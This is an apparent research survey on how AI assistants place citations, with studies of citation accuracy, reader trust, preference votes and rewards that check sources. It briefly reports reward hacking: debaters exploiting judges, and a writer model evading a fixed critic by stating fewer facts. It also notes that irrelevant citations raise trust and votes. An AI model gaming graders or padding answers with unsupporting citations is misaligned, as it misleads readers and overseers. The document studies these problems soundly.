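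Labels based on correct answers can also fail for facts that change. If the answer key is as outdated as the model's training text, a former agency head's name is marked correct, and the model learns that it doesn't need to search. Developers would have to keep the key up to date or retain the fixed rule for officeholders.

There is no agreed answer about the effects of rent control to put in an answer key, so Wikipedia's editors are a better source of labels for claims on that topic than the model's own score.

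## Whether models cite the claims most likely to be wrong

However developers train an assistant, they can check afterwards whether its evidence goes where the errors are. An assistant that follows the error-risk rule should back the claims it tends to get wrong more often than the ones it tends to get right. The test compares two rates:

P(backed | wrong) and P(backed | right)

We can test whether an assistant cites the claims most likely to be wrong by comparing the share of its wrong claims that come with evidence to the share of its right claims that do. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims and gets 10 of them wrong. If it cites a source for 8 of the 10 wrong claims and 45 of the 90 right ones, the rates are 80% and 50%, so it tends to cite the more doubtful claims. If it cites half of each group, its citations are unrelated to the risk of error.

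If an assistant does well on this test, its cited claims will look less reliable than its uncited ones. In the example, 8 of the 53 cited claims are wrong (15%), compared with 2 of the 47 uncited ones (4%). But an assistant that searches before it writes can correct errors before the reader sees them. If it corrects seven of the eight errors, only 1 of the 53 cited claims is wrong (2%), and someone who saw only the finished answer might conclude that the assistant cites the claims least likely to be wrong. To test this fairly, an evaluator would first find out which claims the model gets wrong without search, and then check whether it backs those claims with evidence when it can search.

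### Error rates for cited and uncited claims

No published study seems to have run this test, or even to have measured the error rates of cited and uncited claims in the same way. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closest in *ReportBench*. They gave six systems 100 prompts based on published literature surveys and checked the statements in the resulting reports. Two were deep research products, which search at length and write long reports, and the other four were ordinary models with a search tool.

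| System | Cited statements per report | Share that the source supports | Uncited statements per report | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 79% | 38.9 | 96% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 73% | 49.6 | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.9 | 74% | 17.1 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 59% | 9.4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.1 | 45% | 11.5 | 99% |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.2 | 31% | 11.5 | 82% |

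The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that uncited claims are safer. A cited statement fails if its source doesn't support it, even if the statement is true, while an uncited statement passes if two Gemini models with web access judge it correct in most of their six verdicts. Those two models were also among the systems under test, so some of the statements they judged were their own. Li and colleagues also removed common knowledge, the safest kind of claim, from the uncited statements.

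They read OpenAI's 96% as a sign that the system is well calibrated about what it can state without a source. That may be true, but confirming it would require the error rate of the system's cited statements. At these rates, an average report contains one or two wrong uncited statements from OpenAI's product and about four from Google's. Li and colleagues collected these reports in July 2025, and newer systems may do better.

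Other researchers have collected some of the data needed to compare cited and uncited claims, but haven't made the comparison. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a program that checks both kinds of statement, but its score is the share of all statements that are right. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks only claims that could change its verdict on a report, using the pages the report cites and, if necessary, further search results. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten models with search but did not evaluate the 8,069 answers without citations, which would show what models do when they assert claims without evidence.

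In a coarser comparison, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories in six languages and told them to cite any sources they used. The chatbots that cited most often weren't reliably the most accurate. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Six chatbots are too few to show much about whether citing more often goes with being more accurate.

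The chatbots did worst on Hindi questions, answering 79% correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They also cited sources least often in Hindi, in 86% of answers, compared with about 94% in English, French and Turkish. So citations were rarest where errors were most common, the opposite of what the error-risk rule requires. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that both problems arose because the search tools found too little relevant material in Hindi. A poor search leaves a model with a worse answer and fewer pages to cite.

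### Citations on claims from memory

Abbas and colleagues planted false values in the retrieved passages and compared how often models cited claims drawn from memory with how often they cited claims drawn from the passages. Their experiment has the same form as the test, except that it groups claims by where they came from instead of by whether they are true.

In one example, the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed to 1952 in the passages. The model still wrote 1977, so it must have relied on memory, yet it cited three passages.

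Small details of the method greatly affect the results. At first the researchers changed only the text of each passage, not its title, so a model could still get the right year from a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they changed the titles too, the measured share of claims that one model made from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The four larger models cited claims from memory about as often as other claims, with two citing them slightly more often and two slightly less. Whether these models cite a claim therefore doesn't seem to depend on where it came from. If claims from memory are more likely to be wrong, as they are when the claim is about who currently heads an agency, the models' citations don't reflect that added risk.

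But the experiment can't show whether claims from memory are wrong more often, because the researchers planted the errors in the passages. A model that relied on memory gave the film's true date. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, the model followed its altered passages and answered 29 June 1967, which is forty years too early. It cited two of those passages, so its citations correctly showed where the claim came from.

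Developers often check citations with a program that judges whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether four such programs gave lower scores to claims the six models made from memory than to claims they took from the passages. The programs averaged 0.53 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The researchers say this happens because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. That explains ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit their experiment, because they had removed the original value from every passage. For one model, the cited passage contained the claimed value for 96.5% of the cited claims taken from the passages, but for none of the 35 claims made from memory. A program that searched the cited text for the claimed year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. So the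 checkers also failed because they overlooked dates that didn't match the claim when the passage was on the right subject.

Abbas and colleagues got a better signal by comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed value with and without the passages. This scored 0.79 on average. The method mostly detects whether the model already knew the value, not whether it used that knowledge. Of the claims that one model could have made without the passages, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

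Whether it is worth warning readers about suspected claims from memory depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing such a claim is c times as bad as a false alarm, warnings pay only when

share of warnings that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false warning is as bad as a missed error, warnings help only when more than half of them are right, and the best result was 45%. If a missed error is three times as bad, more than a quarter must be right. With that weighting, warnings cut the total harm from both mistakes by 32% for the largest model, but by less than 8% for each of the other five.

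Van Dort and Heuss help explain why a model might cite claims without regard to how likely they are to be wrong. They gave a small model the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which parts of the network affected the citation. Many parts contributed, but the model's representation of its own answer wasn't among the most influential. When they took the parts that promote citing and amplified them by 20%, the model supplied a missing citation in over 90% of cases, and its answers barely changed.

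Developers could therefore make a model cite more or less often without changing its answers. Making it cite more would add citations everywhere, including for the freezing point of water. The researchers didn't test whether the model's confidence affects how often it cites, so they can't rule that out. But the name matching they found would lead a model to cite any page that mentions the right agency, however old the page is.

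### Citations that don't support the claim

Citing the riskiest claims would do little good if citations seldom supported the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports on 130 questions, then checked each citation. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

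This last measure is called "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain, so a true claim with the wrong link fails too. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This is harsh when the link was meant to cover only the last sentence, and it counts many uncited claims as cited.

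Researchers limited how many times two models could use their search tools and measured the share of claims that the cited pages supported. Allowing more tool use lowered that share.

| Limit on tool use | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every setting, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up which page contains what as the number of pages grows. This would produce wrong links on both true and false claims, and the figures don't show how many were on each.

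They also noticed that when models gave more citations, a smaller share of those citations tended to support their claims, and suggest that it may be better to cite selectively. This advice could backfire, because the easiest way for a model to raise its support rate is to cite claims that have an obvious source, such as a date, and leave a claim about the effects of rent control uncited. Its citations would be excellent, but the reader would have no evidence for the claim that most needed it.

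*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found a similar pattern in biomedicine when it tested three open models on questions that researchers haven't settled. Only 0.7% of 4,863 citations were to papers or trials that don't exist. Of the real citations, 15.9% or 10.6% led to a paper that didn't support the claim, depending on which of two language models judged them. People without medical training flagged even fewer, so the true rate is uncertain.

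One of these answers stated that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the answer named the right trial. Jeong did not detect a relationship between such citations and whether the answer otherwise rested on good evidence. A wrong citation is therefore a reason to look for a better source, but only weak evidence that the claim is false.

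### Correct answers with unsupported claims

At the request of the *New York Times*, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, measured both truth and support in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Its software entered questions from SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 hard factual questions, and saved the summaries and the text fragments they cited. One language model judged whether each summary answered the question correctly. Another, which Oumi built, judged whether the cited text supported every claim in the summary.

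About 91% of the summaries gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The sources supported 67% of individual claims. A summary that answers the question counts as correct, but a single unsupported aside keeps it from counting as fully supported.

Out of 100 summaries, 39 were correct and fully supported, about 52 were correct but not fully supported, and about nine were wrong. Oumi doesn't say how many of those nine were fully supported, so we can't tell whether support is a sign of truth. Among the correct summaries, 43% had full support. If the share was the same among the wrong ones, a reader couldn't use full support to tell correct summaries from wrong ones.

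Oumi repeated the study after Google moved the summaries from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. More answers were correct, but more claims lacked support. Oumi doesn't publish the size of either change. The newer model may have memorized more facts and so draw more of its claims from memory rather than from the sources it displays. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model of one family to 13.3% in the largest.

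Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of its answers are wrong. Google prefers a smaller set that it has checked itself. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two sets. That addresses the complaint about wrong answers but not the one about unusual questions. Oumi has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes its checking model and sells a platform for building similar ones. It reports checking that model by hand on just 25 accurate summaries.

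How often claims appear unsupported depends heavily on how much of the source the checker reads. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared claims with the full text of every cited page and found that 11% were inconsistent with it, a third of Oumi's figure. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. The two studies used different questions and standards, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* accepted vague support. But a fragment of a page will often leave out text that confirms a claim. Oumi acknowledges that it can't know exactly which text Google's model read.

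Some of these mismatches aren't errors. Weather pages change constantly, so a forecast that was right when Google wrote the summary could disagree with the version of the page that the researchers saved hours or days later. A checker will have the same problem if it compares last week's answer about who heads an agency with today's staff page.

### Outdated answers and the pages they cite

There is direct evidence that, for facts that have changed, poorly supported claims are more likely to be wrong. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, and six setups of open models on 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive.

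In one case, Luna was told that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched PayPal's site once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old article on the site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

When the researchers asked for a source and the model gave an outdated answer, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations. When the answer was current, this happened in 6 of 694. A checker that caught every contradiction would flag 33 citations, 27 of them for outdated answers. Checking whether the cited page supports the answer can therefore be a very good way to find outdated answers, even though the checkers in Abbas and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell where a claim came from. It would miss an outdated answer whose cited page is equally outdated.

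The models gave these citations for wrong answers even though opening one page would have exposed many of the errors. When they answered from the short extracts in the search results, 6.4% of their answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. One model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about footballers when it had to find the right page among the search results, but none when it was given the page directly.

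Models sometimes give an outdated answer even after reading a current page. Walters and colleagues gave three of the open models a prompt with a player's old club and a page naming the new one, then examined the models' layers. In some failures, the new club led in the later layers, but the old one overtook it just before the model answered. So for a claim about who heads an agency, an assistant should open a current page, and a second program should check that the name in the answer matches the name on the page.

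### Whether models search when they are unsure

The best evidence that a model can search for help when it is most likely to be wrong comes from mathematics. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) let a small Llama model search a collection of mathematical texts whenever it detected a gap in its knowledge. The model searched on 38.8% of 500 competition-style problems and solved 50.6% overall. It solved 63.7% of the problems on which it didn't search, which implies that it solved only about 30% of those on which it did.

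The model searched on about 55% of the problems it got wrong and 23% of those it got right. Searching changed some answers, but this hardly distorts the comparison, because it fixed 25 answers and spoiled 25 relative to the same model working step by step without search. The decision to search was therefore a useful sign that an answer might be wrong, even though the texts the model found didn't improve accuracy overall.

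Part of the gap could come from the model recognizing hard problems. It searched on 14% of the problems at the easiest level and 60% at the hardest, so the ones it left alone were easier. Without search, the model solved 44.2% of all the problems, and adjusting for the difficulty levels of the ones it left alone raises that to about 48%. This is still well below 63.7%, so rated difficulty explains only a small part of the gap. Differences in difficulty within each level could explain more of it.

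The signal was weaker on easier problems. On a grade-school set, the model searched on only 7% of problems and solved 84.2% of the others, barely more than the 83.2% it solved overall. Most factual claims in an ordinary answer resemble these problems, because the model usually gets them right and there is rarely an obvious reason to doubt them.

This experiment tested searching and didn't require the model to cite anything. The result would apply to citations most easily in a product where every search produces citations, as web search does in Claude. Mathematics may also be a favorable case, because a model working through a problem can reach a step it can't complete, whereas recalling an outdated name involves no such step. Shakya and colleagues tested one model with 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

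Jeong found the opposite pattern in two of the three biomedical models. On a set of harder questions, GLM-5.1 gave 65% of its answers without using any search tool and DeepSeek-V4 gave 62%, compared with 22% for Qwen3.6. Many of the answers without a search were refusals, which contain no claim to back, so these percentages overstate the problem. The models gave the rest from memory, which is least likely to be enough on questions like these.

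Searching wouldn't have improved the scores much. GLM-5.1 passed 26.6% of the hardest questions with its tools and 30.8% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. No paper settles an unsolved question, so a model that searches only when it expects to find the answer has little reason to search. The effects of rent control raise a similar problem, because a reader needs sources to see who disagrees and why, even if those sources don't make the model's answer any more likely to be right.

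## Whether readers and graders use the evidence

Cited sources help only readers who look at them, and few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

Many of those people probably had a simple question and no reason to doubt the answer. But people also check little when asked to judge whether an answer is right. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students that task with nine assistants from mid-2025. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with an assistant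 whose references were poor. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the browsing data.

At such low rates, a citation that an assistant adds after writing its answer will catch few errors, so d stays low in the error-risk formula.

### What a citation does to trust

A citation affects readers even if they never open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, paid 303 people to ask a chatbot any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and were cut to three sentences. Each participant always saw either zero, one or five citations per answer. The citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer, but some participants instead got results from other people's questions, so their links were random.

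Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation produced nearly all the increase, and the difference between one and five was small enough to be chance. The figures only weakly support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations raise trust. After they adjusted for age, education and other traits, valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Individual ratings typically varied by more than two points, so the effect of random citations could easily be chance.

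Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) did this at least once, but participants checked only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Even this overstates how much they checked, since seeing an address is much less than reading the page. Of the people with five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those with a single citation. The type of question made no clear difference.

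People tended to trust an answer less if they checked it. Ding and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On that reading, people check because they doubt the answer, though checking could also make them doubt it. Participants who checked a random citation showed no clear loss of trust on the next few questions, so any doubt that checking caused didn't last.

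Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, give firmer evidence about bad links. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults Google's AI summaries on nine subjects, from gun control to adult vaccines. Adding links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. Links clearly raised trust on three of the nine subjects, including inflation but not vaccines.

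Li and Aral also colored the text to show how confident the model was, which lowered trust even when the colors marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. A company that wanted only to raise trust would therefore add links, whether or not they worked, and hide the model's uncertainty.

### Two sets of votes that disagree

Developers often learn what people want by showing them two answers and asking which is better. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected over 12,000 such votes on a public website, where anyone could put a question to two unnamed models, most of them with web search. The researchers then estimated how much each feature of an answer helped it win:

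log-odds that A beats B = A's strength − B's strength + β × (A's feature − B's feature)

The strengths are those of the models that wrote the answers. The feature might be the number of citations, in which case a positive β means that voters tended to favor answers with more citations.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model read the cited pages and label each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equal, an answer with a one-unit lead on the study's scale in supporting citations wins 57.2% of votes, compared with 56.7% for the same lead in irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no clear effect. Some irrelevant citations were hard to spot because the page covered a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond what the page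 said.

Researchers voting on scientific questions were more discerning. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered votes mainly from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training for the task. The table gives β for both studies.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
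| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 |

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety by entropy, so an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2 bits, and one that cites a single paper four times scores zero. A lead of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Researchers would therefore tend to prefer an answer that cites four papers once each to one that cites the same papers three times each.

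The pattern was the same in a second set of 169 comparisons by people with or working toward PhDs. These annotators also marked answers down when the citation numbers in the text didn't match the reference list.

Much of the disagreement between the two datasets is probably due to who voted. A researcher may recognize a paper from its authors and year and know without opening it that it doesn't fit the claim, but someone who asks which laptop to buy can't judge an unfamiliar blog that way. The SciArena models also drew on the same scientific papers for both answers, whereas Search Arena's models cited sources ranging from news sites to social media.

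Access to the sources is a weaker explanation, because SciArena's voters could consult the cited papers and Search Arena's voters could presumably follow links too. Neither study reports how often voters opened the sources.

The results also depend on the statistical controls. Zhao and colleagues found a slight preference for more citations in SciArena's votes, but Hou and colleagues found the opposite after controlling for variety, length, content and the models that wrote the answers. Longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, and Search Arena's voters preferred long answers. Miroyan and colleagues don't say whether they controlled for length when comparing supporting and irrelevant citations, so the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may partly be a preference for length. But controls can't fully explain the difference between the studies' results, because Zhao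 and colleagues used much the same method as Miroyan and colleagues and found that bad citations counted against an answer.

### Graders that can't open the sources

Developers often replace human voters with automated graders to save money. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open models, which could read the answers but not the sources. On the SciArena pairs, all four models favored varied citations by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 points for the researchers.

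The effect of citation count varied by grader. The answer with more citations lost 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained for grading, and 2.1 points with Llama, but having more citations made no clear difference with Gemma or Qwen. In the smaller dataset, the graders didn't penalize mismatched citations the way people did.

Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years lowered the graders' preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses so that titles led to the wrong pages lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. A wrong address is worse for a reader who wants to check a dose, but a grader that can't follow links is unlikely to notice it.

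Training on such judgments would reward an assistant for looking well sourced. Suppose a judge opens a citation with probability k. An irrelevant citation gains g points if the judge doesn't open it and loses m points if the judge does. Adding it pays on average when

(1 − k) × g > k × m

To remove the incentive to add irrelevant citations, the penalty has to be nine times the gain if judges open 10% of citations, and 99 times the gain if they open 1%. Real penalties may be far smaller. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, when participants had checked an answer's random citations, the average rating was 7.55, only slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

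### Rewards that check each source

Developers can raise k to 1 by using software during training to fetch every cited page, judge whether it supports the claim and adjust the reward accordingly. Miroyan and colleagues' labeling program already does all of this except adjust the reward.

*Veri-R1* (2025) uses a strict reward of this kind to train fact-checking models. The model labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, it earns the full reward only if it has found all the evidence in the answer key, so it can't get full credit for confirming only part of a claim. A similar rule for assistants would withhold full credit from the aspirin advice whose quote left out the starting week.

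This reward works only if the checker is accurate, and it tests whether the evidence supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. An assistant could also raise its score by making fewer claims. Checking everything is also expensive. Miroyan and colleagues collected over 20,000 web documents for 780 conversations, about 26 for each, and kept the sample to that size partly because of the cost.

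### Letting a critic choose what to dispute

It takes less work to check only the claims that someone disputes, as in the default-and-challenge model of conversation, and a second AI model can be the challenger. This idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a proposal for helping people judge answers too difficult for them to check alone. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

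"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge needs evidence about passports but doesn't have to compare the destinations themselves.

This can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. To check her answer directly, the judge would have to test every number. So Alice also states how many primes are in each half of the range. If the halves add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the halves add up in each round and whether that one number is prime.

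*RLAC* (2025) applies a similar idea to writing short biographies. One model writes the biography, and a critic names a fact that is likely to be wrong. A program then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If it is wrong, the critic gets the reward, and otherwise the writer does. Let R(c) be 1 if claim c is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

every claim is correct if and only if min R(c) = 1

The minimum is the score of the worst claim, so if a critic could always find that claim, nobody would need to check the others.

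The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters. The reward model in the second row scored whole answers without checking any facts.

| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% | 438,949 |
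| Check disputed facts | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% | 76,800 |

Checking only disputed facts worked about as well as checking every fact and took less than a fifth as many checks. The two-point difference in accuracy matters less because the test covered only 50 topics. The reward model did much worse than either method. On four-sentence biographies, it lowered the share of correct facts from 70% to 65%.

The critic has to keep learning during training. In an experiment with a smaller model, the writer learned to get past a fixed critic by stating fewer facts. About 82% of its facts were correct with either critic, but it gave 17.8 correct facts per biography with the fixed critic and 21.6 with the one that kept learning. The checker's verdicts must also be reliable. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the writer ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

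Telling the checking model that a critic picked a claim can also bias it toward rejecting that claim. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), which adapts the method to answers about clips with transcripts, therefore withholds this information. It also filters out claims that the answer never made, so the critic can't win by inventing an error.

These systems use the critic to train the writer, but an assistant could also use one to decide which evidence to show. The critic would dispute a claim in the draft, and the assistant would have to back it with a source or remove it. The critic would act somewhat like an opposing lawyer, which a private conversation lacks.

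### Whether debate helps the judge

When a dispute can't be settled by looking up one fact, the judge has to weigh the arguments. Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate helps judges do this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares two that used questions about short stories. Debate helped judges who couldn't read the story, but not judges who could read it for a limited time. The debates that helped were also longer and let judges ask questions. A reader who never opens a source is more like the judges who couldn't read the story, and could benefit from a critic that quotes the relevant passage.

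In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and people chose which statement they believed, once before reading the debate and once after. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the researchers had arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the topic.

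AI judges benefited less reliably. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. So a developer who uses a weaker model as the judge to save money can't assume that debate will improve its verdicts.

Training with debate has also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and others, who found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns tricks that score well without giving better answers. Wells and others found that it improved mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, but all four worked less well as the model being overseen became stronger.

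### The five claims with a critic

A good critic would accept the freezing point of water but dispute the claim that 1 January 2000 was a Sunday. Checking a calendar would settle the dispute.

A critic rewarded only for finding errors looks for the claim most likely to be wrong, so it might use its one objection on a doubtful but harmless date and ignore the painkiller dose, which has a 3% risk of error. Designers could instead weight the critic's reward by the harm an error would do, so that it picks the claim with the largest expected harm (p × L).

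A critic trained on the same old text as the assistant would probably accept an answer that names an agency's former head as its current one, so the critic would need to search too. No reference work settles which side is right about rent control, but the critic could still make the assistant show the best study against its claim. A reward for supporting citations alone would give the assistant no reason to do this.

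## How to measure good judgment about evidence

A developer who rewards supporting citations will get more of them, including for claims that needed none. To reward good judgment, the developer needs a score that depends on which claims the assistant backs. Standard citation scores help find bad links, but they don't measure whether the assistant backed the right claims.

### Recall and precision

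Liu and colleagues, who want a source for every statement about the world, scored their four search assistants with two fractions:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

If an answer contains ten statements, its citations fully support six of them, and nine of its twelve citations are good, then recall is 60% and precision is 75%. An assistant that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

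A source that supports only part of a sentence can still be a good citation. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Both count as good citations because together they support the whole sentence. If one source had covered both benefits, a second that covered only cholesterol would have lowered precision.

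Researchers often combine the two fractions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example with ten statements, F1 is 67%. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) let models cite passages of any length from a long document. A model could get a perfect F1 by citing the whole document after every sentence, so *LongCite* also measured the length of the cited passages. GPT-4o's averaged about six sentences, which leaves the reader a lot of text to search.

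### An audit of nine search products

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compared what answers cite with what their sources support. Their software splits an answer into statements and builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. In the first grid, it marks a cell if the statement cites the source. In the second, a language model marks a cell if the source supports the statement. A citation is correct if its cell has a mark in both grids. Then

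citation accuracy = correct citations / all citations

citation thoroughness = correct citations / all marks in the second grid

The worked example is an answer with seven statements and five sources. Four of its seven citations are correct, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The second grid has ten marks, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

Accuracy is close to precision, but thoroughness differs from recall. If three listed pages give the freezing point of water and the answer cites one of them, the statement counts as supported for recall, but as only one citation out of three for thoroughness. A claim that no listed source supports lowers recall but leaves thoroughness unchanged, because there is no supporting source to cite. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues therefore report such claims separately, as a share of the statements relevant to the question.

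They put 303 questions to nine products or settings. The table shows the results for deep research and for GPT-5 with ordinary search, as of 27 August 2025. The last column covers only the 168 questions on debated subjects. An answer is one-sided if it makes points for only one side.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
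| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 with search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

(The text of the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%.)

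A citation score can be misleading on its own. YouChat had the second-best citation accuracy and thoroughness in the table, yet three quarters of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. Both scores reflect only the claims that had a source, and YouChat's citations for those were fairly good.

The column on one-sided answers is the most useful for a subject like rent control. Even the best product gave a one-sided answer more than half the time.

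These products have since changed. The figures also depend on the language model that filled in the second grid, whose verdicts on 100 test cases correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). The software left out the linked pages it couldn't read, about 15% of them, so some statements may have counted as unsupported because their source was behind a paywall.

### Statements that no retrieved source could back

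Xu and colleagues think it unfair to penalize a missing citation when the model had nothing to cite. In CiteEval, their scoring method, a person or a language model first decides where each statement came from. If it came from the retrieved passages, the grader rates its citations from 1 to 5, considering whether better passages were available. For example, citing a science fiction script for the concept of inertia lowers the rating if a physics book was available. Statements that repeat the question, follow from earlier sentences or come from the model's memory are marked "not applicable" and don't count toward the average.

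Ratings from the automated version of CiteEval correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings of single statements, compared with 0.41 for an older method that tests only whether the cited text implies the statement. CiteEval is therefore a much better guide to what people think of the citations an answer could have had.

But the exemption lets a model add claims from memory without penalty. If it gives a wrong painkiller dose from memory and no passage mentions the drug, the dose doesn't count toward the score. The score can even depend on whether the model puts two claims in one sentence or two. Xu and colleagues discuss a sentence that says a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. If the passages support only one half, the sentence can't get the top rating, because the reader can't verify all of it. If the model puts the two halves in separate sentences,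 the unsupported one isn't scored and the other can get the top rating.

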